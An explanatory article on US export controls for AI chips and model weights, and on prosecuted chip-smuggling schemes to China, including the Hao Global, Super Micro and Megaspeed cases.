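# Sanctions evasion and black markets for AI chips and models

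## What is restricted, and what counts as evasion?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for any shipment of the most powerful AI chips to China. The American companies that own the strongest AI models also restrict access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, do not offer their services in mainland China. Chinese companies get round both kinds of restriction by buying chips through intermediaries that hide the real customer, renting chips that stay outside China, and using American models through accounts that somebody else opened. Some of this is a crime that carries up to 20 years in an American prison, some of it was lawful when it happened, and some of it only breaches a contract, though newspapers tend to call all of it smuggling or evasion.

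Most of the rules are export controls, which forbid sending an item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Sanctions are broader bans on dealing with a named country, company or person. North Korea is under sanctions, but China as a whole is not. Most Chinese firms can therefore buy American laptops and older chips without trouble, and the dispute concerns a narrow range of very fast processors.

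### Chips, servers and a unit for counting them

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work of training or running a large model. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and other chips are usually compared with its H100, from 2022. The chips usually ship inside servers, which manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro build. A server is a heavy metal box that typically holds eight AI chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A data centre links hundreds or thousands of these servers.

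Training and running large AI models takes many chips. US regulators once used 10^26 training operations as a threshold to identify the most capable systems. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months. Running the finished model takes less computing power, but a model of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, needs the memory of thirteen H100s just to load, and a popular service runs many copies.

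Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by a research group that tracks computing power, converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. On that scale, 60 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 19 H100e, and one B200, from the generation after the H100, equals about 2.5. The unit ignores memory, which matters a lot when a model is answering users. Nvidia's H20 equals only about 0.15 H100e, but it reads from memory faster than an H100. A figure in H100e can therefore understate how useful a shipment of H20s is to a company that mainly wants to run models.

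### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and many never enter the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for a foreign-made item if its makers used certain US software, technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses these.

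The obligation still applies after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". A Malaysian dealer who sends an H100 on to Shanghai without a licence breaks US law, even if no American takes part in the deal. BIS can fine the dealer on its own authority, but a prison sentence requires a Justice Department indictment and, usually, extradition.

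The original seller, such as Nvidia or a server maker, is in a safer position because it is liable for what a reseller does later only if it had "knowledge" of the plan. BIS reads that word fairly broadly. A warning sign in a transaction creates a duty to ask questions, and, as Avellar and Grunewald note, a company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. Even so, a seller who asked, received a plausible answer and shipped can often avoid liability.

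The chip controls also depend on who owns the buyer. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The requirement therefore covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary as well as the parent. This is one reason restricted buyers use front companies, which buy chips in their own names and conceal who is paying.

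BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. For many of them, the requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary chips far too slow to fall under the AI controls. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019, three years before the general chip rules. Foreign foundries also need a licence to send some listed companies chips made with US technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

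The list's weakness is that it works by name, so a listed company can own other companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not listed. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover such affiliates, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The headquarters test still covers Chinese affiliates for advanced AI chips, but the gap matters for all slower chips.

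### The speed limit and its revisions

BIS mostly controls chips through a published technical limit rather than by name, and any chip over the limit needs a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. BIS set the limit at 4,800 in 2022.

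| Date | What Washington did | What it meant for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips over limits on both processing speed and chip-to-chip links | A100 and H100 barred in practice; Nvidia sold versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link test and widened the scope | Those versions barred too; Nvidia designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | H20 exports halted |
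| July 2025 | Told Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume | China then restricted H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | Announced permission for H200 sales; the rule followed on 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips of H200 class |
| November 2026 (position now) | Added licence requirements for five more countries and for large-scale remote use | H200 class still case by case; faster chips still all but barred |

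The first half of the table largely shows Nvidia designing chips to fit within published limits. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded the limit on processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A800 and H800 kept the processing power but had slower links, so the rule did not cover them. After BIS closed that route, Nvidia produced the H20, which had low processing power but fast memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement, by Epoch AI's count. None of this broke the rules. Whether it defeated their purpose is debatable, but BIS evidently thought it did, since it kept revising them.

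The H200 decision loosened the restrictions. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send high-end AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse unless it found a strong reason not to. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now weighs each application on its merits if the chip falls below a ceiling on TPP and has a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with a bandwidth of 4,800, while the B200, at around 8,000, does not. The buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to BIS's announcement.

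The chips pass through the United States for that testing, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the tariff to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that the government would take 25% of the revenue from these sales.

US permission to export AI chips to China has not produced a steady trade. China issues its own import licences for the H200 case by case and requires ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them.

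The five countries in the last row of the table are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose them because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning that someone sends a legally sold chip on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still receive chips in those countries without a licence, provided the exporter reports the transaction.

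### Models are a different case

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training, so a second copy costs next to nothing, while a second H100 costs about as much as the first. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, which means they store the weights on their own machines and sell access through a website or an API, the interface through which programs send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has then lost control of them.

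The US government has tried once to impose a general export control on model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold for weights was more than 10^26 operations in training (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and open-weight models were excluded.

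Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff that month not to enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

The November 2026 rule introduced replacement requirements for chips but none for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the classification for model weights among the provisions that BIS removed. Under general law, an American company still needs permission to give unpublished weights to the North Korean government or to most organisations on the Entity List. But no standing American rule now requires a licence for the weights of a powerful model because of what the model can do.

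In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two named models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), which is the government's account. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The episode suggests that the government can restrict a closed model quickly, even with no general rule on weights in force. Restricting a model that people had already downloaded would be much harder.

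In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies.

Day to day, though, company policy keeps most barred users away from American models. AI companies publish lists of the countries they serve and block connections from elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused any company more than half owned by firms from an unsupported region, wherever that company operates. This rule is close to the headquarters test that BIS applies to chips. Terms of service also commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing one, which limits distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Because these are private rules, the company that wrote them has to detect breaches itself, and its usual remedy is to close the account.

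### Crime, lawful gap, breach of terms

Hao Global, a company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI gives a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. The Justice Department made the case public on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump announced the H200 permission, as The Wire China noted. A guilty plea establishes guilt, while an indictment is only a formal accusation. Most of the large smuggling cases have not got as far as a guilty plea, and Epoch AI warns that the allegations in its database are largely unproven in court.

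Renting chips remotely is the main example of a legal gap in the controls. A Chinese company that remotely used H100s in a Malaysian data centre imported nothing. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described such arrangements as generally permitted, subject to checks on the customer and the use. The November 2026 rule now requires licences for them above a certain scale. People who think the controls should keep computing power away from Chinese developers often count this renting as evasion, even when it was legal.

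A programmer in Shanghai who conceals her location to open an account with an American AI company breaches the company's terms, and the company may shut her out. Ordinarily, she has not violated an export control. She has done more than breach the terms if she pays with a stolen card, which is fraud, or if she works for an organisation under US sanctions.

Whether a shipment is legal can depend on its date. A dealer could ship H20s to Shenzhen without a licence in March 2025, but doing so in May was an offence.

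Whether a sale is illegal also depends on where it takes place. American export controls are not part of Chinese law, and buying or selling a US-controlled chip inside China is not in itself a crime there. The United States may still regard the Chinese buyer as a violator, but it has no extradition treaty with China, so an American indictment has little force against someone who stays in China. The people American prosecutors can reach are mostly sellers and middlemen outside China.

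## How do restricted chips leave the legal supply chain?

In the American court cases, most smuggled chips left the legal supply chain through sales that looked ordinary. A company placed an order, the seller's compliance staff approved it, and a truck collected the goods. The customer had lied about who would use the chips, or where, and the seller could not easily check.

### Who knows the real buyer?

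A chip passes through several companies before it reaches its user. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and does not deal with later buyers. Nvidia sells mainly to companies that a spokesperson described to The Wire China as "well-known partners". Many of these are server builders, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Server builders sell complete servers and sometimes bare baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight AI chips each. They sell directly to large customers and reach smaller ones through distributors, which hold stock, and resellers, which find customers and arrange orders.

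Suppliers tend to know much more about the final user when the deal is large. If a big cloud company orders 20,000 chips, Nvidia and the server builder probably both know which building the chips are going to. If a reseller orders fifty servers for a client, the reseller may be the only company that has spoken to that client, and Nvidia sees only a server builder's order for more chips. The company best placed to spot a false customer is therefore often the smallest one, with the fewest compliance staff. In several of the cases below, prosecutors say the reseller itself was smuggling the chips.

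The companies that move the goods know even less. In the Houston case described below, one American logistics firm received orders that listed the pallets' number, weight and dimensions, but not their contents, according to a BIS agent's sworn statement (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). The firm's representative learned that the boxes held Nvidia products by being in the room when somebody opened them.

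### What sellers check, and how the checks fail

A seller normally starts by checking whether the customer exists and who owns it. For new customers, BIS advises checking when the company was incorporated, where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and whether the purchase fits the company's line of business. A company founded just after the chip controls began in October 2022 deserves a closer look.

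These questions catch careless front companies but are much less effective against a straw buyer, a real company with a local owner that buys on somebody else's behalf. Hao Global, the company at the centre of the Houston case, had a Texas address and a Texas owner. However, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney in Houston as saying that it "had virtually no assets or resources". A seller could reasonably have wondered how such a company could order millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware.

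The customer also signs an end-user certificate, which states who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. If the statement is false, prosecutors can later use the signed certificate as evidence. It is a weak way to stop a shipment, because a customer who plans to divert the goods has a reason to lie on it.

List screening is mostly automatic. Software compares the names in a deal with the Entity List and other lists of restricted parties, and flags any match. A new front company isn't on any list, and the paperwork doesn't name the real customer, so the software finds no match.

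Sellers should also look out for red flags, the export-control term for signs that a deal is not what it seems. Typical ones are a buyer who knows little about the product, a freight company named as the final destination, or payment from an unrelated third party. But a front company hides many of these from the seller. The Wire China reports that two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, while the seller dealt with Hao Global as a customer in Texas.

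Site visits are better because they test the customer's story against physical evidence. A seller can inspect the data centre where the servers are supposed to be, and US officials can carry out an end-use check, which is a visit or enquiry to confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the party the exporter named. But visits are expensive and show only what is in the building that day. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

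A more basic limitation of all these checks is that a seller checks its own customer but rarely its customer's customer. Nvidia checks the server builder and the server builder checks the reseller, and each can do this competently while nobody checks the company that will use the machines. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that even if Nvidia's own diligence were perfect, the chips could still be diverted if a server builder's was not.

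BIS rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. C4ADS adds that recent rules and guidance set out red flags specific to resellers and distributors, but that gaps in enforcement remain. Sellers also have an incentive to accept doubtful orders, because refusing one loses the sale and a seller who accepts a plausible lie will often escape liability.

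### Operation Gatekeeper

The Houston case, which investigators named Operation Gatekeeper, shows these failures in the most detail. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to The Wire China's account of the plea agreement. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part. Lenovo called the deal "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

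The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million, or about $22,500 a chip if every board was full. Hsu falsely told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, when the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The lie made the order look like a domestic sale, which needs no export licence. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Moving goods through a third country is called transshipment, and its purpose here was to hide where the boards were going.

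Hsu's second customer was a Hong Kong logistics company, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time the declared end user was an AI company in Thailand, and exporters did not then need a licence to ship there. BIS agents intercepted the first batch in Atlanta in February.

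After the interception, Fox states, Hao Global arranged another pickup at the same distribution centre on 14 March, and the chips went to a warehouse in New York. Workers there and at a second warehouse in New Jersey covered the Nvidia labels with new ones reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that appears not to exist. A New York shipping company told the US authorities that it was exporting "adapters" that needed no licence, and that their final destination was an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. Such filings ran from 12 March until at least 13 May.

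Hao Global described the goods to Lenovo correctly but lied about the buyer. The shipping documents for one consignment in mid-March named the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient but misdescribed the goods as 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Comparing the two sets of paperwork would have revealed the problem, but Lenovo had one and the shipping company had the other. The export documents named a Colorado company as the American seller, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

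On 10 May 2025, investigators received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse. Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant had no prospect of a reward. On 12 May, an undercover BIS agent visited the warehouse and asked a worker why he was changing the labels. According to Fox, the worker said it was for "export purposes" and that they probably should not discuss it. Agents removed the goods the next day.

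The buyers assumed the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered him $1 million to return them. They insisted on an inspection first, so on 27 May six people checked the boxes against an inventory while agents watched. The money arrived in a bank account that the US government had set up for the purpose. When three trucks came the next morning, BIS formally detained the goods, worth about $30.3 million. They included 91 H200 baseboards, or 728 chips.

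Some of this hardware had not come through Hao Global. Agents found shipping documents from a retailer in Massachusetts and an invoice for 100 H200s that an American supplier had sold to an Australian company for delivery in Australia. One warehouse in New Jersey was evidently collecting chips from several legal sales made under different cover stories.

The $160 million usually cited for the case is the value of what Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Fox estimates that Hao Global's actual purchases came to at least $60 million. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At the price of the first order, they would be worth about $40 million, so perhaps a quarter of the $160 million got through by this channel.

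Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for unlawful export. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could reduce his sentence. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026.

Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors accuse Gong, who owned a New York technology company, of directing the relabelling. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and prosecutors say he organised the six inspectors, agreed that they should not mention China, and discussed giving BIS a false account of who the customer was. Fox dates Yuan's involvement from 21 May 2025, by which time the government already had the chips. In one group chat message, Yuan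 asks how the Hong Kong company is connected to the goods and says the reply to the authorities should be "based on the facts".

President Trump's H200 decision came hours after the Justice Department announced the charges against them, and the defence has argued that the government's dealings with Nvidia and China may help to prove a client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Prosecutors answer that nobody had a licence for these chips at the time of the alleged scheme. The prosecutors seem to have the stronger argument, since the rule on the day of shipment is the one that matters, though a jury might disagree.

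The judge, Kenneth Hoyt, had ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House records about the H200 decision. In June 2026 he withdrew that demand and delayed the trial in the same order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Bloomberg Tax reports that he did not set a new date.

### The California front company

ALX Solutions, in El Monte near Los Angeles, was a smaller operation that allegedly ran much longer. Prosecutors accuse Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of using the company to export controlled chips from October 2022 to July 2025.

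ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The Singapore company did not exist at the address ALX gave, which a visit could have revealed. The case also involves GeForce RTX 4090s, Nvidia's gaming graphics cards, which also need a licence for export to China but are much more widely sold than H100s.

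At 2023 prices, 200 H100s would have cost several million dollars. At the start of August 2025, police arrested Yang, and Geng surrendered. The U.S. Department of Justice charged both with violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Neither entered a plea at the first hearing, where the judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond.

### The Florida real-estate company

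Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, had never completed a property deal despite its name, according to prosecutors cited by EconoTimes. Prosecutors say it bought Nvidia chips instead, and that 400 A100s went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.

The A100 dates from 2020, and 400 of them amount to only about 127 H100e. Dennis reports $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, a correspondingly modest sum. In November 2025, prosecutors charged defendants including Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, who Dennis says ran the company. The head of the Justice Department's national security division accused the group of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts and misleading U.S. authorities".

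The buyer used little disguise. A real-estate agency that orders data-centre processors fails the BIS test of whether a purchase fits the customer's line of business. The chips were shipped anyway, which suggests either that a seller did not ask why the agency wanted them or that somebody gave an acceptable answer.

### The order from Thailand

In the next case, the sellers' checks appear to have worked. Two US citizens and a Hong Kong national allegedly began planning in mid-2023 to obtain servers from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The indictment does not name the company, but it is likely Super Micro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia and Super Micro reported the order, which was worth about $170 million and supposedly for Thai buyers.

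A $170 million server order from an unfamiliar Thai customer is unusual enough for people at both companies to look at it, and the chip designer has reason to care where that much hardware is going. An order for a few dozen baseboards gets much less attention. Smugglers who recognize this will place smaller orders through more companies, which takes more time and adds fees but makes each purchase look routine.

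The three defendants are under indictment, and CRN notes that the two Americans seem to have been executives at IT resellers. If the charge is right, they ordinarily worked as intermediaries between the server builder and the customer, and knew what a convincing order looked like.

### Earthmade Computer

In the most recent of these cases, which is also the largest by value, police arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, California. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling servers with controlled chips to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers contained Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

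Prosecutors say that Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named acceptable end users and destinations. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one transaction in the indictment, in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each, and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. One of Lui's alleged partners later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Someone in Malaysia was evidently asking questions, but it is less clear whether this first drew American investigators to the company.

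Prosecutors allege that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies transport servers for others and have no obvious use for hundreds of their own. Earthmade and its bank could see this warning sign, but the company that supplied the servers could not. If Earthmade took part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege, then the only firm in the chain with both the duty and the information to stop the sale did not want to stop it.

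Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the smuggling count carries a maximum of ten. No court has tried the case yet. An FBI official went further than the Justice Department's summary of the charges, saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The buyer in Kovar's account is based in China but is not necessarily the state.

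### What the prosecutions have in common, and what they miss

Every one of these schemes relied on a place where American sellers could ship chips without a licence. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand appear repeatedly, while Japan, Taiwan, Australia and Canada played smaller parts. Hsu's first order used the United States itself. The smugglers' false statements were therefore nearly always about the end user. In these accounts, only the Houston smugglers disguised the chips as something else, and they did so after BIS had intercepted a shipment.

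The investigators' methods varied much more. BIS intercepted one shipment, an informant revealed a warehouse, two companies reported a suspicious order, and an address in Singapore turned out to be false. Routine screening of a customer's name or certificate seems to have exposed few, if any, of these schemes. But when a check leads a seller to refuse an order, there is usually no prosecution, so the court record probably makes sellers' checks look somewhat less effective than they are.

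In other ways the record is likely to understate the problem. Nearly all of these cases involve people or sellers in the United States, where BIS and the FBI can question a warehouse manager, send in an undercover agent and read bank records. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that people had long suspected smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore, but that the Houston scheme ran directly through the country with the most active law enforcement, and he asked how many similar schemes there were.

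A dealer who buys servers from a distributor in Southeast Asia and sends them to China leaves far less evidence for American agents to find, because the deal may involve no American warehouse or bank account and no false declaration to US customs. Singapore has brought its own prosecution, but such cases are rare. Epoch AI therefore adjusts its estimate of smuggling upwards for cases that enforcement and reporting have missed. It also adjusts the estimate downwards for allegations that may be false or exaggerated.

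Charges also tend to come years after the smuggling. Prosecutors charged Lui in autumn 2026 over servers that left in 2023 and 2024, and most of the chips in these cases are A100s, H100s and H200s. Anyone smuggling the newer B200s and B300s in 2026 may not face a public indictment until 2028, so the court record mostly shows how smugglers worked two or three years ago.

Adding up the dollar values does not give a reliable total either. Dennis gets about $974 million for four cases, including Super Micro's, but that sum combines servers that allegedly reached China with attempted exports and, for Tampa, payments the company received. Some of the facts are also still disputed. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five prosecutions at the start of December 2026, including Super Micro's, and found guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence in the records.

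## What do the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases show?

In the cases above, smugglers lied to the large server builders, whose staff apparently believed them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say two senior people at the server builder helped write the lies. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power, imported even more Nvidia hardware than changed hands in that case. Since 2024, US investigators have been trying to establish whether Megaspeed broke export controls. Prosecutors connected the two cases on 8 December 2026. Neither company faces charges, and only one person has pleaded guilty.

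### The server builder's own executives

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

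The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Some of the servers held B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

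Super Micro had to approve these orders internally, and a customer spending billions of dollars needs a believable reason to own that many servers. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. They also allegedly used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team.

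Jay Clayton, the US attorney who announced the charges, said that the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". A sales executive who arranges a false end user gets credit for a very large sale, so an employer's sales incentives can encourage smuggling.

### What the $2.5 billion figure measures

The $2.5 billion figure that news reports often give for this smuggling case is the approximate value of the servers that Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The March indictment specifically places a smaller amount in China, at least $510 million worth, and only for late April to mid-May 2025. In December, The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) described a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors can charge a conspiracy of that size without showing that every server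 reached China.

In the Earthmade case, the servers in one batch cost about $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 1,800 servers, or about 14,600 chips if each server held eight. The full $2.5 billion would buy around 9,000 servers. Servers with B200s cost more, so the actual numbers are probably lower.

The amount diverted was probably more than $510 million, which the government describes as a minimum, if the other allegations are true. Prosecutors say the defendants staged "thousands" of dummy servers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China, so presumably thousands of machines were missing. But nobody has publicly accounted for the whole $2.5 billion.

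The few weeks that account for the $510 million ended at about 15 May 2025, the compliance date for the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The buyers may have been hurrying to move servers through Southeast Asia before that date.

### Holds, leases and dummy servers

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious of Company-1. As the orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access.

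The auditors had good reason to check whether Company-1 had space for the servers. Prosecutors say that Chang helped to produce false lease agreements that made the company appear to have enough data-centre space. But a lease is weak evidence. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 9,000 of them would need around 90 megawatts, before cooling. A power supply of that size is much harder to fake than a lease, and an auditor could have asked the landlord or the electricity company about it.

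The audits also included physical inspections. For an August 2025 audit by Super Micro, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers that Company-1 had bought. The real servers had already gone to China. An auditor who counted boxes, or checked the labels against a list of serial numbers, could have found nothing wrong.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Sun and another broker then prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 by unpacking them, moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and repacking them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, and it announced the charges about three months later.

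The three men faced the same three counts. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States each carry up to five. Police arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang was already a fugitive. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of court papers and news reports.

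Sun's plea makes it harder to argue that there was no scheme, but prosecutors still have to prove separately that Liaw and Chang joined it.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. An audit found about 86,000 of them. That left around 50,000 unaccounted for, worth about $1.7 billion at the average price of the imports. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips.

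The gap is a reason to investigate, but a missing chip is not necessarily a smuggled one. It might be in transit, in another warehouse, or in a box that the auditors did not open. If they counted before the last deliveries arrived, those deliveries would also inflate the gap. Nvidia's statement could therefore be right even though the auditors did not find every chip. On the other hand, the alleged dummies in the Super Micro case show why it matters how auditors identify chips, since a serial number on a box is much weaker evidence than a server they have switched on.

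Megaspeed also had an obvious lawful use for a large stock of chips outside China, because renting their computing power to Chinese customers was generally permitted at the time. Investigators therefore need evidence that hardware moved to China or that Megaspeed was not entitled to receive it. Showing that Megaspeed served Chinese companies is not enough.

The second possibility depends on the headquarters test, which concerns where Megaspeed and any parent company have their headquarters. The result therefore depends partly on who owns Megaspeed. Alice Huang led the company until 2025, and The Straits Times reports that a person familiar with the case told Reuters she is the "Owner-1" mentioned in the December indictment. An individual owner's nationality does not settle whether the company meets the test.

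### How the suppliers and the government responded

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for possible chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) describes the later steps. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

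The joint statement gives no result for the June check. In any case, a visit could have covered only a small part of the stock, because 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers at eight chips per server, and Megaspeed has subsidiaries outside Singapore.

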